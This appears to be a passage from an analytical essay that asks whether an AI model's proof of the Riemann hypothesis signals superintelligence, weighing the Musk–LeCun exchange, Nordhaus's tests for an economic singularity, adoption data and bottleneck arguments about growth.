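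### What Musk and LeCun meant

The Riemann proof also set off the exchange between Elon Musk and Yann LeCun. On 21 November, Musk called the proof a feat of superintelligence. A day later, he said that superintelligence and the singularity had arrived, in reply to a joke by the commentator Liv Boeree about how the zeros of a function now affect an AI company's value. El Cronista notes that Musk didn't name a model or offer specific evidence. LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere, and that robots can't match what an eight-year-old does without training.

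Musk seems to have meant a system that outdoes everyone at something extraordinarily hard. LeCun's standard also included outdoing people at ordinary tasks, including physical ones. Superintelligence has to cover nearly all cognitive work, so an impressive result in one field of mathematics isn't enough. But cognitive work doesn't include physical skill, so robots are a weak counterexample. The 20-hour example is a better one because it concerns how quickly a mind learns something new.

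LeCun didn't answer the claim about the singularity, and Musk didn't explain it. If Musk meant accelerating change, the results from May to November support him in mathematics. If he meant a limit to prediction, he could cite forecasters' poor results. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Clay prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was decades too late. But these errors don't show that the future is unpredictable in principle.

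Understanding AI suggests two possibilities about an intelligence explosion, and the proof is consistent with both. Proving the hypothesis may resemble the mathematical work of making models more capable, in which case AI progress could speed up. But the skill may not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, and a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

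### Why proof sped up first

Alessandro Masullo's rival proof shows how much the computer check matters. Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI and showed it to colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made the draft public hours after Alpöge released his proof.

Checking a draft like Masullo's takes months. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that people have used AI to find possible problems in the argument and that mathematicians are still working through it. Alpöge's proof is vastly longer but took about a day to certify.

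A quick and exact check also helps during the search, because a model can discard thousands of failed attempts with very little time or computation. Biologists and engineers usually have to wait for the results of physical tests. If a biologist needs the result of one six-month mouse study to design the next, she can run only twenty in ten years, however quickly AI plans each one.

AI can still shorten such work by choosing better experiments, so that the answer takes five rounds instead of twenty. It can sometimes replace experiments altogether. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that nobody has measured, but DeepMind trained it on shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Fields without such data will probably speed up later.

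The burst in mathematics may also be partly temporary. If a new model can solve a tenth of the open problems that people have written down, it will solve them within weeks, and then new solutions will stop until a better model arrives or people pose new problems. A few months of results are not enough to distinguish this from lasting acceleration.

### Nordhaus's tests

Even a revolution in pure mathematics might leave the economy unchanged. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has no immediate practical applications. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to detect an economic singularity, by which he meant growth that keeps accelerating because of computing and AI.

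His central question is how easily information technology can replace other things, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, companies buy so much more computing that spending on it rises by 19% relative to spending on labour, which leads toward a singularity. If the elasticity is 0.5, relative spending falls by 29%, so computing becomes a smaller part of the economy even though it improves fastest, and this does not lead toward a singularity.

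A simple growth model shows why capital's share of income matters. If capital grows as fast as output and the number of workers stays the same,

growth of output = *a* / (1 − *k*)

where *a* is the yearly improvement in technology and *k* is capital's share of income. With *a* at 1%, output grows by 1.7% a year when *k* is 40%, by 5% when it is 80% and by 20% when it is 95%. As *k* approaches 100%, growth has no upper limit, because machines can then produce more machines without needing scarce human labour.

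The table applies four of Nordhaus's tests to the United States. The figures for productivity and income shares are approximate and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Growth keeps rising | 2–3% a year in 2024 and 2025, up from 1.5% in 2005–2019 but no faster than in 1995–2004 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 100% | 46% in late 2025, against an average of 37% in 1947–2000 |
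| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | A boom in data centres, but still small beside all existing capital |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rises toward 100% | Rising, from a low level |

Nordhaus found in 2021 that most of his tests showed no sign of a singularity. The two exceptions were capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital, and even their trends implied that a singularity was roughly a century away. Newer figures for capital's share imply a similar timescale. If it rose by nine percentage points in about 25 years and continues at that rate, it will take about 95 years to reach 80%. Much of the rise came before language models existed, and economists disagree about its causes.

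Investment has changed the most. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. The increase equals about 1% of American output, although some of the money goes abroad. If a country's capital is worth three times its yearly output, extra investment of 1% of output increases that capital by a third of a percent. With *k* at 40%, that adds only about 0.13 percentage points to growth.

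These tests use past data, and if the threshold view is right, they may show nothing unusual until AI can do most research and most work. The productivity figures here end before Astra's release. Official statistics can also understate the early benefits of a technology, because most of the time companies spend reorganising and retraining doesn't count as output. The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity had begun by 2025, but weak evidence about the 2030s.

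### From faster work to more output

Evidence from software shows that gains from AI shrink before they reach customers. In a study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. If coding took 36% of the time and became 2.8 times as fast, while design, testing and approval took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. Programmers may also be writing longer code or starting more projects they never finish. The missing downloads are a separate problem, since users have limited time for new programs.

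McKinsey's 2026 survey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Among American firms of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cites. At that pace, it would take almost five more years for half of American firms to use AI.

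### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this gap to last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of people and institutions changing how they work. Each stage moves at its own speed, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't produce an equally large and sudden change in how people work.

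Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect caution where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that hospitals adopted widely, but an outside study found it missed two-thirds of cases.

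They are right that access to a technology isn't the same as use. In 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but, by the estimate they cite, it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The comparison with electricity may still exaggerate the delay, since a company can get a better model overnight without rebuilding anything. AI can also help with the reorganisation, for example by rewriting old software, but it helps much less when the obstacle is a regulator, a union agreement or a manager's reluctance.

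### Weak links

Another economic argument applies even after everyone has adopted AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. If so, improvements elsewhere would do little to raise growth.

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes half of it ten times faster. That half now takes 30 minutes and the other half still takes five hours, so the whole job takes 5.5 hours and is only about 1.8 times faster. The automated half is now 9% of the total time, so making it infinitely fast would save only another 30 minutes.

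For example, the cost of a calculation has fallen by a factor of many billions since the 1940s, yet growth in the leading economies didn't explode. Calculation became so cheap that it no longer limited most work.

The reply is that AI may speed up the slow half too. If AI doubles the speed of the remaining five hours of work, the whole job takes three hours and is 3.3 times faster than originally. If it makes that work ten times faster, the whole job is also ten times faster. The later gains are much larger than the first ones, so modest results now are compatible with very rapid growth later.

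The strength of that reply depends on why the slow half is slow. If it requires judgement that AI hasn't yet learned, better models could remove the limit, and METR's recent tests show some improvement of this kind. Better models wouldn't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, because the five years are part of what it measures. Other work is slow because people want other people to do it, such as looking after a child or deciding a court case, and more capable models may not speed it up at all.
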